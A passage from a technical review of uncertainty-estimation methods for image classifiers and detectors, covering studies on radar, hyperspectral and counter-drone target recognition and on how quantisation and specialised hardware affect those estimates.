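The versions also used different formulas, which may account for much of the gap. YOLO11n applies a logistic function to each raw class score separately, so every class confidence can be low when a box probably contains nothing. Hofstätter used those confidences for the plain detector but applied softmax before computing entropy for the ensemble and dropout. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose one box has a raw score of 3 for "truck" and −4 for each of the other 79 classes, and a second box has −1 for "truck" and −8 for the others. The detector's confidence is 0.95 for the first and 0.27 for the second. Softmax gives 0.93 for both,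 so the weak detection has the same entropy as the strong one.

The evidential version fits this explanation, since its formula uses the detector's own confidences and it nearly matched the plain detector. A fairer test would apply "one minus the highest confidence" to the averaged outputs of the three heads and of the dropout passes. Without that test, the study shows only that these particular scores did worse, not that combining several predictions makes a detector's uncertainty estimates worse.

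The third limitation is that none of the test sets introduced unknown classes. The study measured how well uncertainty identified wrong detections of known classes, and Hofstätter says unknown classes might give the added methods more to detect. Some of the errors were also misplaced bounding boxes, which disagreement about the class may not reveal.

Even so, the result agrees with much of the earlier evidence on detectors. Feng et al. and Kassem Sbeyti et al. both found that dropout added little for the computation it required, although GroupEnsemble improved calibration in fog.

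### A crash simulation that favoured dropout

Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, reached yet another ranking. The network used the thickness of two steel parts to predict how far one point on a steel bumper beam would move at 101 moments during a crash. Chavare trained it on 85 simulated crashes and tested it on five. The dropout version learned its own dropout rates, as in *Concrete Dropout*, and used 50 passes. The ensemble had ten members.

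Each method's band extended two standard deviations either side of its average prediction. If the errors followed a bell curve and the bands were the right width, about 95% of the true values would fall inside them.

| Measure | MC dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|
| True values inside the band | 100% | 42.2% |
| Average width of the band | 13.8 mm | 7.7 mm |
| Average prediction error | 4.50% | 2.89% |

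The ensemble predicted the movement better but was badly overconfident. In two of the five crashes, the members made nearly the same wrong prediction, so the spread between them did not reveal the error, and only 5% and 6% of the true values fell inside the band. Chavare also used only this spread, leaving out the variance that each member of a standard deep ensemble predicts.

Coverage and shift detection are different tests, and the ensemble did better than dropout at detection despite its poor coverage. Chavare gives a thickness range of 1.4 to 2.6 mm for one part, but in three of the five test crashes that part was thicker than 2.6 mm. The ensemble's bands were 10 to 11 mm wide for those three unfamiliar designs and only 2.4 and 3.7 mm wide for the other two. The dropout bands were 12.6 to 15.3 mm wide in all five and didn't separate the two groups. This is weak evidence, because there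 are only five cases and most of the widening came from one ensemble member that had trained badly.

The study's results apply only weakly to target recognition. Its network had just two design variables as inputs, and its output changed smoothly with them, which makes it easy for separately trained members to make similar predictions. An image classifier takes in many thousands of pixel values and assigns one of several separate classes. A movement prediction that is wrong by 3 mm can still fall inside a wide uncertainty band, but a class label has no such margin because it is either right or wrong. A classifier also has no direct equivalent of a wide band for an object that belongs to none of the known classes.

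### Why the rankings conflict

Much of the conflict comes from treating error detection and shift detection as one task. Error detection requires high uncertainty when the system labels a blurred truck as a tank, while shift detection requires it for every image from a new camera, including those the system labels correctly. The Mahalanobis score detected shifts well but was the worst method for detecting errors. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest using two scores side by side. The Mahalanobis score and the plain network's uncertainty had a rank correlation of only 0.15 on ImageNet, so they gave largely separate information.

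The kind of shift also matters. Distortion such as fog weakens or scrambles the features of a known object, which often lowers a plain network's confidence, but an unknown vehicle can have sharp, strong features that happen to match a known class. A ranking of methods from fog tests therefore gives little guidance about decoys or new vehicle types.

Rankings also depend on the network and its training data. Mucsányi and colleagues found substantially different rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for nine of the 13 tasks they tested. On ImageNet, uncertainty estimates still detected errors almost as well even when distortion pushed accuracy below 25%, but on CIFAR-10 they got worse at it as accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that the variety of images in ImageNet explains the difference. If so, a classifier trained on a small set of military images may behave more like the CIFAR-10 networks.

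For detectors, the choice of base model can matter more than the choice of uncertainty method. Müller and colleagues compared dropout with stochastic depth, which skips whole blocks of layers at random. The two methods performed similarly under shift, but the rise in entropy differed sharply between detectors. Someone who tested only one of these detectors could attribute a property of the detector to the uncertainty method.

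Uneven effort across methods can also decide a comparison, especially when researchers are presenting their own method. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) compared its method with an ensemble of three members that differed in the order of their training images, which creates less disagreement than different starting weights. The paper also used a diagonal covariance for the Laplace approximation on ImageNet because of limited computing resources, although Daxberger and colleagues advise against that version.

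*VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) reports a calibration error of 0.010 for its own single-pass method and 0.044 to 0.102 for the alternatives. The abstract mentions ensemble methods among those alternatives, but the list of ten methods compared includes no deep ensemble. The best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.4%, whereas even the small MobileNet-V2 reached 94% in Ahmed and colleagues' tests. The result may be sound for the networks used, but it doesn't show that a single pass can replace a strong ensemble.

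### Comparisons at equal computing time

Few of these studies give each method the same amount of computation, but some of the differences can be calculated. In Ovadia and colleagues' image tests, the ensemble did better than dropout under strong shift while using ten passes instead of 128, although it stored ten times as many weights. Most of its benefit came from the first five members. On a Jetson-class module, where computing time is a tighter limit than memory, this favours an ensemble over full dropout.

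Temperature scaling is the best alternative to an ensemble when there is time for only one pass, since its median calibration error on distorted CIFAR-10 images was close to the ensemble's. However, it adds no information about which images are unfamiliar, and it did much worse than the ensemble under strong distortion.

Another option is to run one network on altered copies of the image. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) tested this with a network that marks blood vessels in retinal photographs. Using six mirrored or rotated copies gave an AUROC of 0.881 for finding wrongly marked pixels, compared with 0.722 for 30 dropout passes, and ran 3.1 times as fast. The comparison again mixes two formulas, variance for the copies and mutual information for dropout, and the network applied dropout only just before the output. Rotated copies also make more sense for retinas or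 overhead images than for images from a forward-looking camera, where objects rarely appear upside down.

The comparison with a larger single network is still incomplete. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the filters in every layer of their plain and dropout networks and found no improvement under medium or strong shift. These wider networks needed about four times the arithmetic of the original network, while the ensemble needed ten times. Abe and colleagues later found that a much wider network could match a four-member ensemble on shifted images of known classes.

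Hofstätter's dropout version took three times as long per frame as the plain detector, so a considerably larger plain detector could have run in the same time. It would probably have found more objects and might have given better warnings. None of these studies compares a large plain detector with a full ensemble of small ones at equal latency on objects of unknown classes.

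## What has been shown on military sensor data?

Few tests on military sensor data have been published, and most use simulated scenes or the MSTAR radar images. In the most relevant test, combining 25 networks made unknown vehicles easier to reject when the training data included some real radar images, but not when every training image was simulated.

### Unknown vehicles and ships in radar images

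Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, two of whom work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, tested this in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (2025). They trained ResNet-18 networks to recognise ten kinds of target in radar images and to reject everything else. Most of the training images came from a radar simulator, and they added between 0 and 250 measured ones. Three other kinds of target appeared in training as examples to reject. The remaining kinds to be rejected appeared only in the test.

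Their rejection score is the overall strength of the features just before a network's last layer, averaged over the ensemble's members. It does not measure disagreement between members. Training makes these features strong for the ten known targets and weak for the examples to reject.

| Training images | Measure | One network | Ensemble of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | AUROC for unknown targets | 0.823 | 0.797 |
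| Simulated only | Accuracy on known targets | 43.2% | 35.2% |
| Simulated plus 250 measured | AUROC for unknown targets | 0.912 | 0.952 |
| Simulated plus 250 measured | Accuracy on known targets | 86.2% | 92.2% |

An ensemble can be less accurate than its members when they tend to make the same mistake. Suppose each of 25 networks labels a tank correctly 40% of the time and otherwise calls it a truck. Even if their errors are independent, a majority vote is right only about 15% of the time. The drop in AUROC is less certain. Flynn and colleagues write that ensembling improved the AUROC for every amount of measured data, but their own figures for simulated data alone show a drop. They also compare each ensemble with only one network, so a gap of 0.026 could be chance.

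Even the better ensemble made many mistakes once it had to apply a threshold. Its accuracy, counting both correct labels and correct rejections, was 74.0%, compared with 71.0% for a single network. Many of the errors were unknown targets that it accepted as one of two known types. Adding a small network that learned to combine the members' outputs raised accuracy to 76.3%.

Flynn and colleagues don't report running times. Klein and colleagues measured 35 ms per pass for a ResNet-18 on a Raspberry Pi 4 processor core. At that speed, 25 members would take almost 0.9 seconds per image. Most of the improvement came from the first few members, so a smaller ensemble would probably keep much of it.

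Monte Carlo dropout did much worse when Awais and colleagues used it to flag unknown ships in satellite radar images. With ten passes per image, even the best of their six networks had an AUROC between 0.490 and 0.520 for all three ship types in both datasets, so the spread between passes was no better than guessing at identifying unknown ships. They had expected this because they applied dropout only in a small classifier on top of a frozen network, so all ten passes started from the same features. The result counts against this low-compute form of dropout, but doesn't show whether dropout deeper in the network would help.

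The same study includes a real change of sensor, between a satellite with a resolution of about 20 metres and one with a resolution of about 1.5 metres. When Awais and colleagues trained on the coarse images and tested on the sharp ones, one network was 64.5% accurate because it labelled nearly every ship as cargo, and cargo ships make up 64.5% of the sharper set. It identified no tankers or fishing boats correctly. The feature-distance score had flagged unknown tankers well, but it was often close to chance at detecting wrong labels, both within one dataset and across the two.

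### Manipulated images

An opponent can try to alter how a vehicle looks to radar so that a classifier mislabels it. In *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024), Ye, Kannan and colleagues at the University of Southern California and the US Army's research laboratory tested whether disagreement among a network's sampled predictions reveals such alterations. They trained three variational networks on the ten MSTAR vehicles and used mutual information as the warning signal. The alterations cut the accuracy of three classifiers from 97–98% to between 8% and 48%.

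The AUROC for telling altered images from unaltered ones was close to 0.9 for all three networks at all three levels of alteration. The next table shows the range.

| Unaltered images wrongly flagged | Altered images flagged | Altered images missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66–86% | 14–34% |
| 20% | 81–92% | 8–19% |

The software also highlights the pixels that most influenced the label, to show a human analyst where an image may have been altered. It found 69% to 94% of the altered spots when it highlighted 100 pixels, and 24% to 74% when it highlighted ten.

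This is good evidence that disagreement carries some information about manipulation, but the test favoured the method. Ye and colleagues chose each threshold using 50 altered images of the same kind as those in the test, and a defender may not have such images. They didn't try alterations designed to change the label while keeping disagreement low. They also didn't compare mutual information with an ordinary network's confidence, so the benefit of the extra passes is unknown.

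In *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem in humanitarian demining. They used a public set of 5,952 simulated images of grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets. They ran a ResNet-50 classifier, with a 10% dropout rate just before the last layer, 100 times per image. It labelled all 248 clean test images correctly.

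They report uncertainty values for individual pictures rather than an AUROC:

| Picture | Label | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | Correct | 0.222 |
| Same picture, first kind of manipulation | Wrong | 2.454 and 5.614 |
| Same picture, second kind of manipulation | Wrong | 0.278, 0.434 and 0.555 |
| A different picture, with noise | Correct | 0.839 |

Lekhak and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty can flag unreliable predictions. It clearly did so for the first kind of manipulation. But all three wrong labels from the second kind had lower uncertainty than the correctly labelled noisy picture, so any threshold that flagged them would also flag that picture. Only the training pictures contained noise, so the noisy picture came from the training set. Lekhak and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and say it needs validation on real images.

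(The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, so the larger values in the table must come from something else, presumably the raw class scores. A supplier's "uncertainty of 0.5" therefore means little without the formula behind it.)

With dropout only before the last layer, the output of the earlier layers could be cached, so 100 passes would take barely longer than one, but this setup would have the same weakness as in the ship study. Lekhak and colleagues report only a training time, about 25 minutes on a workstation graphics card.

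### Hidden targets in hyperspectral scenes

A hyperspectral camera records hundreds of narrow wavelength bands for every pixel, so software can recognise a material by its spectrum even when the material fills only part of a pixel. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear security laboratory, published three related tests on simulated images of a suburb of Rochester, New York. The targets were green discs scattered through the scene, some partly hidden under foliage.

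In *Hyperspectral Image Target Detection Using Deep Ensembles for Robust Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), Sahay, Ries and colleagues trained neural networks on half of one scene, simulated at noon in a mid-latitude summer atmosphere. They tested them on the other half under nine combinations of three atmospheres and three times of day. They compared two ensembles, one of ten small, fully connected networks and one of ten convolutional networks, which are usually used for images, with a Bayesian neural network trained by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC is a slow procedure that draws thousands of weight settings and comes closer to the true posterior the longer it runs.

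A prediction counted as highly confident if an 80% interval around the estimated target probability lay entirely above 0.8 or entirely below 0.2. The next table gives the share of pixels that met this test.

| Test conditions | Bayesian network | Fully connected ensemble | Convolutional ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same atmosphere and time as in training | 81% | 99% | 91% |
| Same atmosphere, later in the day | 74–79% | 98–99% | 90% |
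| Subarctic summer | 66–88% | 99% | 89–90% |
| Tropical | 50–53% | 96–97% | 90–91% |

The Bayesian network became much less confident in the tropical atmosphere, while the ensembles' confidence hardly changed. Sahay and colleagues consider the fully connected ensemble overconfident but recommend the convolutional one. In the one shifted scene for which they give details, both ensembles found faint targets better than the Bayesian network. Averaged over all nine scenes, the convolutional ensemble and the Bayesian network detected about equally many targets at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1% of empty pixels. Steady confidence is appropriate if accuracy is steady too, but those averages don't show whether it was.

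The ensembles' intervals also have a weakness, in that they measure how precisely the ensemble's average is known rather than how much its members disagree. Their width is proportional to the spread of the members divided by the square root of the number of members, so adding members can make this kind of ensemble look more confident about an unfamiliar scene even if the members disagree just as much. If nine members give a target probability of 1 and the tenth gives 0, the average is 0.9 and the interval starts at 0.77, which is too low for the pixel to count as highly confident. With 18 members giving 1 and two giving 0, the average is still 0.9, but the interval starts at 0.81 and the pixel counts as highly confident.

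*Target Detection on Hyperspectral Images* (Ries, Adams and Zollweg, 2022) compares MCMC with variational training of one Bayesian network on the same nine scenes. At a false alarm rate of 5%, and counting only highly confident pixels, the MCMC version detected 95% of the pixels that were one-fifth target, while the variational version detected 25%. The two performed equally well when the target filled more than about 40% of a pixel. A 5% false alarm rate is high for this task, since it would mean tens of thousands of false alarms in a scene of 1.5 million mostly empty pixels.

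MCMC training took 21 minutes on a server processor and variational training took 4 seconds. Ries, Adams and Zollweg regard 21 minutes as acceptable, but the network had only about 500 weights. MCMC also takes a lot of computation in use if the software runs every weight setting drawn during training. With about 4,000 settings, classifying 1.5 million pixels would take roughly 5.5 trillion operations. A ten-member ensemble of networks this small would need about 14 billion, which is less than the hypothetical 10-million-weight detector needs for one pass, and its weights would fit in 20 kB.

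In *Comparing the quality of neural network uncertainty estimates for classification problems*, a Sandia team that included Ries and Adams compared five methods on the training-condition scene. The true target probability for each pixel is unknown, so they also ran the methods on 100 artificial datasets with known probabilities. A good 90% interval should contain the true probability 90% of the time.

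| Method | Highly confident pixels in the scene | True values inside 90% intervals | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network, MCMC | 81% | 91% | 0.04 |
| Ensemble trained on resampled data | 78% | 84% | 0.04 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 74% | 67% | 0.04 |
| Deep ensemble | 71% | 48% | 0.04 |
| Bayesian network, variational | 27% | 59% | 0.08 |

The deep ensemble's intervals were the least reliable of the five, although its calibration error was as low as any. According to Ries and colleagues, its intervals were less reliable because its members differ only in their starting weights, so their spread doesn't reflect how much the result might have changed with other training examples. Resampling the data for each member adds that source of variation without extra computation.

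This advice conflicts with the finding by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues that resampling made their ensembles worse. The amount of data may explain the difference, since they used large public datasets and Ries and colleagues argue that national security problems often have few examples. But the artificial datasets had only two input values per example and the networks had two layers of ten units, so the results are weak evidence about image classifiers. The intervals also weren't tested on unfamiliar inputs.

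### Cameras that watch for drones

Systems that detect hostile drones have to avoid false alarms from birds. Sahay, Birch and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification-Based Unmanned Aircraft System Detection using Deep Ensembles*, combined several object detectors and tested the ensemble on images from deployed cameras. They report few false alarms on wildlife and significantly fewer errors than with single detectors.

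A journal article later that year, *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems Using Deep Ensembles* (2022), reports low uncertainty on familiar images and high uncertainty on out-of-distribution ones. The out-of-distribution images were ordinary test images that the researchers deliberately altered, not images of drone designs or bird species missing from the training data. The result therefore supports using an ensemble to detect degraded or altered pictures, but it provides little evidence of how the ensemble would respond to a new type of drone.

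In continuing work at Sandia, Darling, Hesu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI*, generate synthetic pictures with different drones, weather, terrain and birds, and look for those on which their models, mostly ensembles, are uncertain. They then generate more pictures like these, retrain and measure the uncertainty again. This can fill gaps in the training data where the ensemble members disagree, but it will miss cases where they confidently make the same mistake.

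Darling and colleagues found, in preliminary results, that the model is less likely to be correct when its uncertainty is high. They have not yet worked out which conditions cause the uncertainty, or how high it must be before the system should alert an operator or decline to answer.

### Gaps in the published evidence

None of these studies appears to use images from combat or from a missile's seeker. Armed forces may have run such tests in secret, as they have good reasons to do. Even landmine datasets often stay unpublished for security reasons, as Lekhak and colleagues note.

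Natural shifts are also rare. The Sandia atmospheres are simulated, and the manipulation studies altered existing pictures. In sonar research, Orescanin, Olson and colleagues trained a dropout network and a variational one to recognise imaging errors that were also simulated (*Classification of Imaging Artifacts in Synthetic Aperture Sonar With Bayesian Deep Learning*). The change of satellite in the ship study is real, but the ships are civilian. Klein, Carr and colleagues (2022; a different Klein from the author of the embedded-hardware thesis) came closer to field conditions in *Quantifying uncertainty in machine learning for hyperspectral target detection and identification*, which compared an ensemble with a simpler linear method on airborne infrared data containing real targets.

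Only the hyperspectral studies compare several of the main methods on the same data. Ries and colleagues compared five, and Klein, Carr and colleagues assessed dropout, ensembles and variational networks. The radar studies compare an ensemble with a single network, or dropout with scores from a single network, but none compares ensembles against dropout. No study here tests a Laplace approximation or a weight-sharing imitation of an ensemble on military targets.

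None of the studies appears to have measured latency, memory or energy on an embedded processor. Sandia's ensembles of tiny networks would run easily on a Jetson, but they classify each pixel separately by its spectrum. With an ordinary camera or a radar seeker, a network has to recognise an object by its shape, so it has to be far larger.

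## What happens to the estimate when the network is compressed for the chip?

Most published scores for uncertainty methods come from networks using 32-bit numbers on a workstation. A drone usually carries a compressed version, typically with 8-bit numbers and sometimes with fewer weights. In tests, uncertainty estimates have mostly held up at 8 bits. At 4 bits and below, they can fail even when accuracy looks normal.

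### Rounding and removing weights

Quantisation restricts each weight to a small set of values. In the simplest scheme, with $B$ bits and a largest weight of size $w_{\max}$, those values are evenly spaced with a step of

$$\Delta = \frac{w_{\max}}{2^{B-1}-1}.$$

With 8 bits and a largest weight of 0.5, the step is 0.0039. A weight of 0.1234 is 31.3 steps from zero, so the software stores the integer 31, which stands for 0.1220, an error of about 1%. With 4 bits, the step is 0.071 and the stored integer is 2, which stands for 0.143, an error of 16%.

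The software usually rounds the intermediate results as well. It sets their range by running sample images through the network. Engineers call this step calibration, although it doesn't check whether the confidence figures are right. A supplier's "calibrated 8-bit model" may therefore never have had its confidence figures checked.

Pruning removes weights that contribute little. Setting individual weights to zero saves time only on a chip that can skip zeros, while removing whole channels makes the network smaller on any chip.

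### Accuracy can hide the damage

*Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (Borras, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites three earlier studies that found 8-bit rounding did little harm to Bayesian networks. One converted a variational ResNet-50, which then ran up to 6.9 times as fast on a server processor, with a quarter of the memory and essentially the same calibration. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) reports an improvement for models that link images and text. In an 8-bit version that lost at most 2% accuracy, the gap between average scores on familiar and unfamiliar inputs grew from 1.29 to 1.53. Coarser rounding made the two groups' scores overlap more.

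Borras and colleagues tested the effect of using fewer bits in a small variational network with two hidden layers of 100 units. They trained it on handwritten digits, some deliberately ambiguous, and used mutual information to detect pictures of clothing. One version rounded only the weights drawn from the stored means and variances, while another also rounded the means and variances themselves.

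| Version | Measure | 32 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rounded | Accuracy | 97.6% | 97.3% | 96.8% | Guessing |
| Both rounded | AUROC | 0.847 | 0.864 | 0.747 | Collapsed |
| Drawn weights only | Accuracy | 97.6% | 97.7% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Drawn weights only | AUROC | 0.847 | 0.754 | 0.779 | 0.599 |

With only the drawn weights rounded to 2 bits, the network still labelled 96.4% of the digits correctly but detected clothing little better than guessing. The general pattern is more reliable than the exact figures, which vary erratically. For example, a third version, which rounded only the means and variances, had a higher AUROC at 3 bits (0.931) than at full precision. Uncertainty doesn't always fail before accuracy does. In simulations for a different chip, Klein found that the two collapsed together when the number of bits was too low.

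Compression can also make a network less accurate on shifted images. *Recti-Q* (2026), a study of small computers for robots, rounded the weights of image classifiers to 4 bits. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, but in the worst case it fell by 4 points on sketches. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026), heavy distortion lowered a full-precision network's accuracy by 28.7 points and a 3-bit version's by 48.4 points. These figures don't show whether confidence fell along with accuracy.

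A simple model shows one reason for this fragility. *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) treats each weight's rounding error as random, anywhere between half a step down and half a step up. Such an error has a variance of $\Delta^2/12$, so a weighted sum of inputs $x_j$ picks up an error with variance

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{12}\sum_j x_j^2.$$

Random noise in the image raises the sum of squares on average, which makes the rounding error larger. Fog lowers contrast, so it may not have this effect.

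Pruning seems to harm calibration less. *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs* (2024) found that removing individual weights lowered the calibration error of two common classifiers at every level tested. Removing up to 40–50% of filters or channels left the error similar or lower, and removing more didn't raise it much. But calibration is a poor guide to how a network handles unknown objects, and pruning might remove a channel that carried the feature distinguishing such an object.

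### Do the members still disagree?

Separately trained networks should keep most of their disagreement after 8-bit rounding, because their weights differ by far more than one rounding step (for example, 0.12 in one member and −0.31 in another). Monte Carlo dropout should also be fairly safe, because its masks switch units off completely. However, none of these studies measured the AUROC of a full deep ensemble before and after rounding, so this remains an expectation.

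Rounding removes small differences more easily. Suppose a variational network has a weight with mean 0.1220 and standard deviation 0.0005. With the 8-bit step of 0.0039, a sampled value would have to differ from the mean by almost four standard deviations to round to a different integer. Practically every pass would use the same value, so the weight would add nothing to the disagreement between passes.

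Rounding the standard deviations themselves can do similar damage. If they range up to 0.1 and the software stores them in 4 bits with even spacing, the step is 0.0067. A standard deviation of 0.001 then rounds to zero, which erases the uncertainty in that weight. Borras and colleagues avoided this by spacing the stored values logarithmically, with finer steps near zero.

Nam and Lee (2024), in *Ex Uno Pluria*, used rounding to create an ensemble from one trained network. For each copy, they rounded every weight up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. In the 4-bit example above, 0.1234 is 1.73 steps from zero, so it would have a 73% chance of rounding up to 2 and a 27% chance of rounding down to 1. They tested this on ImageNet with four sizes of image classifier, making ten copies of each. In the table, disagreement is their own measure of how much the copies' predictions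 differ.

| Weights in the network | Wrong labels: one, 32 bits | Wrong labels: ten, 6 bits | Wrong labels: ten, 4 bits | Disagreement: 6 bits | Disagreement: 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 24.3% | 24.5% | 29.8% | 0.024 | 0.489 |
| 22 million | 18.5% | 18.5% | 21.1% | 0.014 | 0.268 |
| 87 million | 18.2% | 18.1% | 17.5% | 0.006 | 0.088 |
| 307 million | 16.5% | 16.4% | 16.0% | 0.003 | 0.037 |

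Copies of the smallest network, which is closest in size to a drone's detector, disagreed the most, but the network gained nothing from this disagreement. Its ten 4-bit copies gave worse probabilities than a single copy rounded to the nearest 4-bit values. The copies disagree because of rounding noise and stay close to one trained solution, so their disagreement is a doubtful measure of missing knowledge. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) examines whether the same kind of disagreement reveals mistakes in small language models.

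For larger models, several compressed copies can outperform one uncompressed network in the same memory. Nam and Lee found this with 5-bit copies of three models with between 300 million and 8 billion weights. But the comparison favours the ensemble, because a single network can be compressed too. One copy of the 307-million-weight classifier in the table had a 16.5% error rate at both 32 and 6 bits, so using one 6-bit copy would free four-fifths of the memory for a larger network.

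*Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) compared ensembles with single networks that had the same total number of weights. It found cases where several thin networks predicted labels more accurately than one wide network, and in those cases their probabilities were better too. That helps on a microcontroller, where memory is the tighter limit. On a Jetson-class module, compression helps an ensemble mainly if it shortens each pass. Nam and Lee have no timings to test this because they only simulated the rounding.

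### Why the tests need repeating on the final build

A confidence threshold chosen on a workstation can be wrong for the compressed network even if every label stays the same. Suppose rounding lowers the confidence for a correctly labelled truck from 0.97 to 0.80. Accuracy doesn't change, but a system that requires 0.9 now withholds the label. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) also points out that accuracy tests miss such changes because they check only the top answer, and adds that close decisions are the most fragile.

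*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a rule that withholds uncertain answers. Rounding to 4 bits lowered the accuracy of three language models by 2.8 to 3.7 points, and one of them also withheld more answers. A short retest can mislead. In 50 trials, an 8-bit model exceeded the permitted error rate 24% of the time, compared with 8% at 16 bits, but with more trials the 8-bit figure was 11%.

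Other changes happen when software converts the network for the chip:

- **Different arithmetic.** Two programs may add the same numbers in a different order. This hardly matters for 8-bit integers, which add up exactly in any order. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) compared two such programs and found one to four differing results out of 524,288 at each size tested, never by more than the last stored digit. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, the differences grew as the sums got longer.
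- **Merged layers.** Conversion software often saves time by multiplying a normalisation layer's scale into the preceding weights. Suppose this makes one channel's weights ten times larger, up to 5.0, while another's stay below 0.5. If both share one 8-bit step, the second channel has only about 12 steps on either side of zero instead of 127. A separate step for each channel avoids the problem. Merging could also undo the memory savings of a Tiny Deep Ensemble, whose members differ only in their normalisation layers, by producing a full set of weights for each member.
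- **Replaced operations.** A chip may not support every function, so an engineer may substitute a simpler one. In a 7-bit network that Borras and colleagues trained with ReLU, unfamiliar and ambiguous pictures got similar uncertainty scores. With SoftPlus, a smooth alternative that takes more computation, the two groups stayed apart. They trained a separate network for each function, and swapping the function after training could do more harm.
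- **A different camera pipeline.** The onboard camera may sharpen, compress, crop or resize its frames differently from the software that prepared the training images. The network then meets a distribution shift on every frame, even in good weather.

A useful retest therefore runs frames from the actual camera through the final build and measures calibration, AUROC and the share of images that cross the threshold. Temperature scaling is easy to refit because it has only one parameter, but restoring lost AUROC may require a different form of compression or new training. Automatic compression tools may not preserve AUROC either. Klein's tool, Galen, for example, sets the compression of each layer by balancing accuracy against measured speed.

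### FPGA designs for Monte Carlo dropout

Several groups have designed hardware that makes repeated random passes more efficient. FPGA designs are the closest to practical use because the chips are already on sale and some missiles contain them for other purposes.

In *Algorithm and Hardware Co-Design for Efficient Complex-Valued Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Monte Carlo dropout into networks for radar data. They classified patches of satellite radar images with networks of five and ten convolutional layers, using three passes per image.

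| Network | Hardware | Latency, three passes | Power | Energy, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers | Desktop graphics card | 9.65 ms | 112 W | 1.08 J |
| Five layers | FPGA | 0.70 ms | 3.8 W | 0.003 J |
| Ten layers | Desktop graphics card | 16.7 ms | 112 W | 1.87 J |
| Ten layers | FPGA | 3.64 ms | 4.7 W | 0.017 J |

The FPGA's advantage would probably be much smaller over a Jetson than over a large desktop card, because networks this small leave most of the desktop card idle while it still draws power. The FPGA latencies come from the design software's reports, not measurements on the board. Three passes give a very noisy estimate of disagreement, and classifying image patches is easier than finding vehicles in a whole scene.

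Dropout circuits take up moderate space. In a small digit classifier, one dropout layer increased the use of two kinds of logic element by about 10%. Fixed masks need even fewer resources. *Hardware-Aware Neural Dropout Search for Reliable Uncertainty Prediction on FPGA* (2024) found that the fastest designs used Masksembles in every position. It reports 0.9 ms and 0.004 J per image, and speeds five to six times those of two earlier FPGA designs, though the speed comparison is loose because those two designs couldn't run the same network.

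### Computing inside the memory

An ordinary chip uses much of its energy moving weights between memory and arithmetic units. In-memory chips avoid this by storing each weight as an electrical property of a device and multiplying by passing a current through it. These devices vary at random, which is a problem for ordinary networks but useful for Bayesian ones.

*Bringing uncertainty quantification to the extreme-edge with memristor-based Bayesian neural networks* (Bonnet, Hirtzlin and colleagues, 2023) describes an ensemble stored in memristors, which keep the resistance set by a voltage pulse, though it is not exactly the intended value. The team programmed many copies of a two-layer network and used these errors to make the copies differ. The network sorted heartbeats into nine classes of irregularity, and the team reports energy savings of orders of magnitude over a microcontroller or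 an embedded graphics processor. The network used 75 arrays of 1,024 memristors, with two memristors for each stored weight. One copy of a detector with 10 million weights would need about 260 times as many memristors.

Enciso, Niu and colleagues (2026) wrote *A 185 TOPS/W/mm2 Bayesian Inference Engine with 640 aJ, Write-Free FeFET GRNG* with search-and-rescue drones in mind. These drones waste battery power whenever they descend to check a false detection. They note that an existing digital design uses about 6.2 times the energy of an ordinary network for every sampling pass, because it must generate a random number for each weight and write the result back.

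The circuit stores random states in 16 tiny transistors, then adds the currents from a random eight each time. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight, and the sums roughly follow a bell curve. The transistors need programming only once, which matters because rewriting wears them out. If they were rewritten 10 million times a second, they would last less than 30 hours, even under generous assumptions about their durability.

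Each random number takes 640 attojoules (6.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ J) to generate, so ten passes through a network with 10 million weights would use about 6 × 10⁻⁸ J on random numbers, which is negligible. The multiplications take additional energy. The "185 TOPS/W/mm²" in the title is efficiency divided by chip area, so it isn't directly comparable with a Jetson's specifications.

In-memory hardware doesn't make every method efficient. Ahmed and colleagues point out that it is difficult to process a batch of copies together on memristor chips, so even their weight-sharing ensemble has to run its members one after another.

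### Randomness from light

Klein's thesis describes a photonic prototype that computes with light and uses the light's natural flicker as its source of randomness. *Probabilistic Photonic Computing with Chaotic Light* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Borras and colleagues, 2024) gives the details. Tiny cells on a chip dim the light to multiply by a weight, and merging the beams adds the results. Four colours of light flicker independently, so the device draws four samples at once, at a combined rate of 70.4 billion samples a second.

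Brighter light fluctuates more, so the amount of randomness depends on the size of the signal. Dividing each signal among nine time slots weakened that dependence. The standard deviation fell from 0.47 with all the light in one slot to 0.29 with the same total spread evenly, because the fluctuations partly averaged out.

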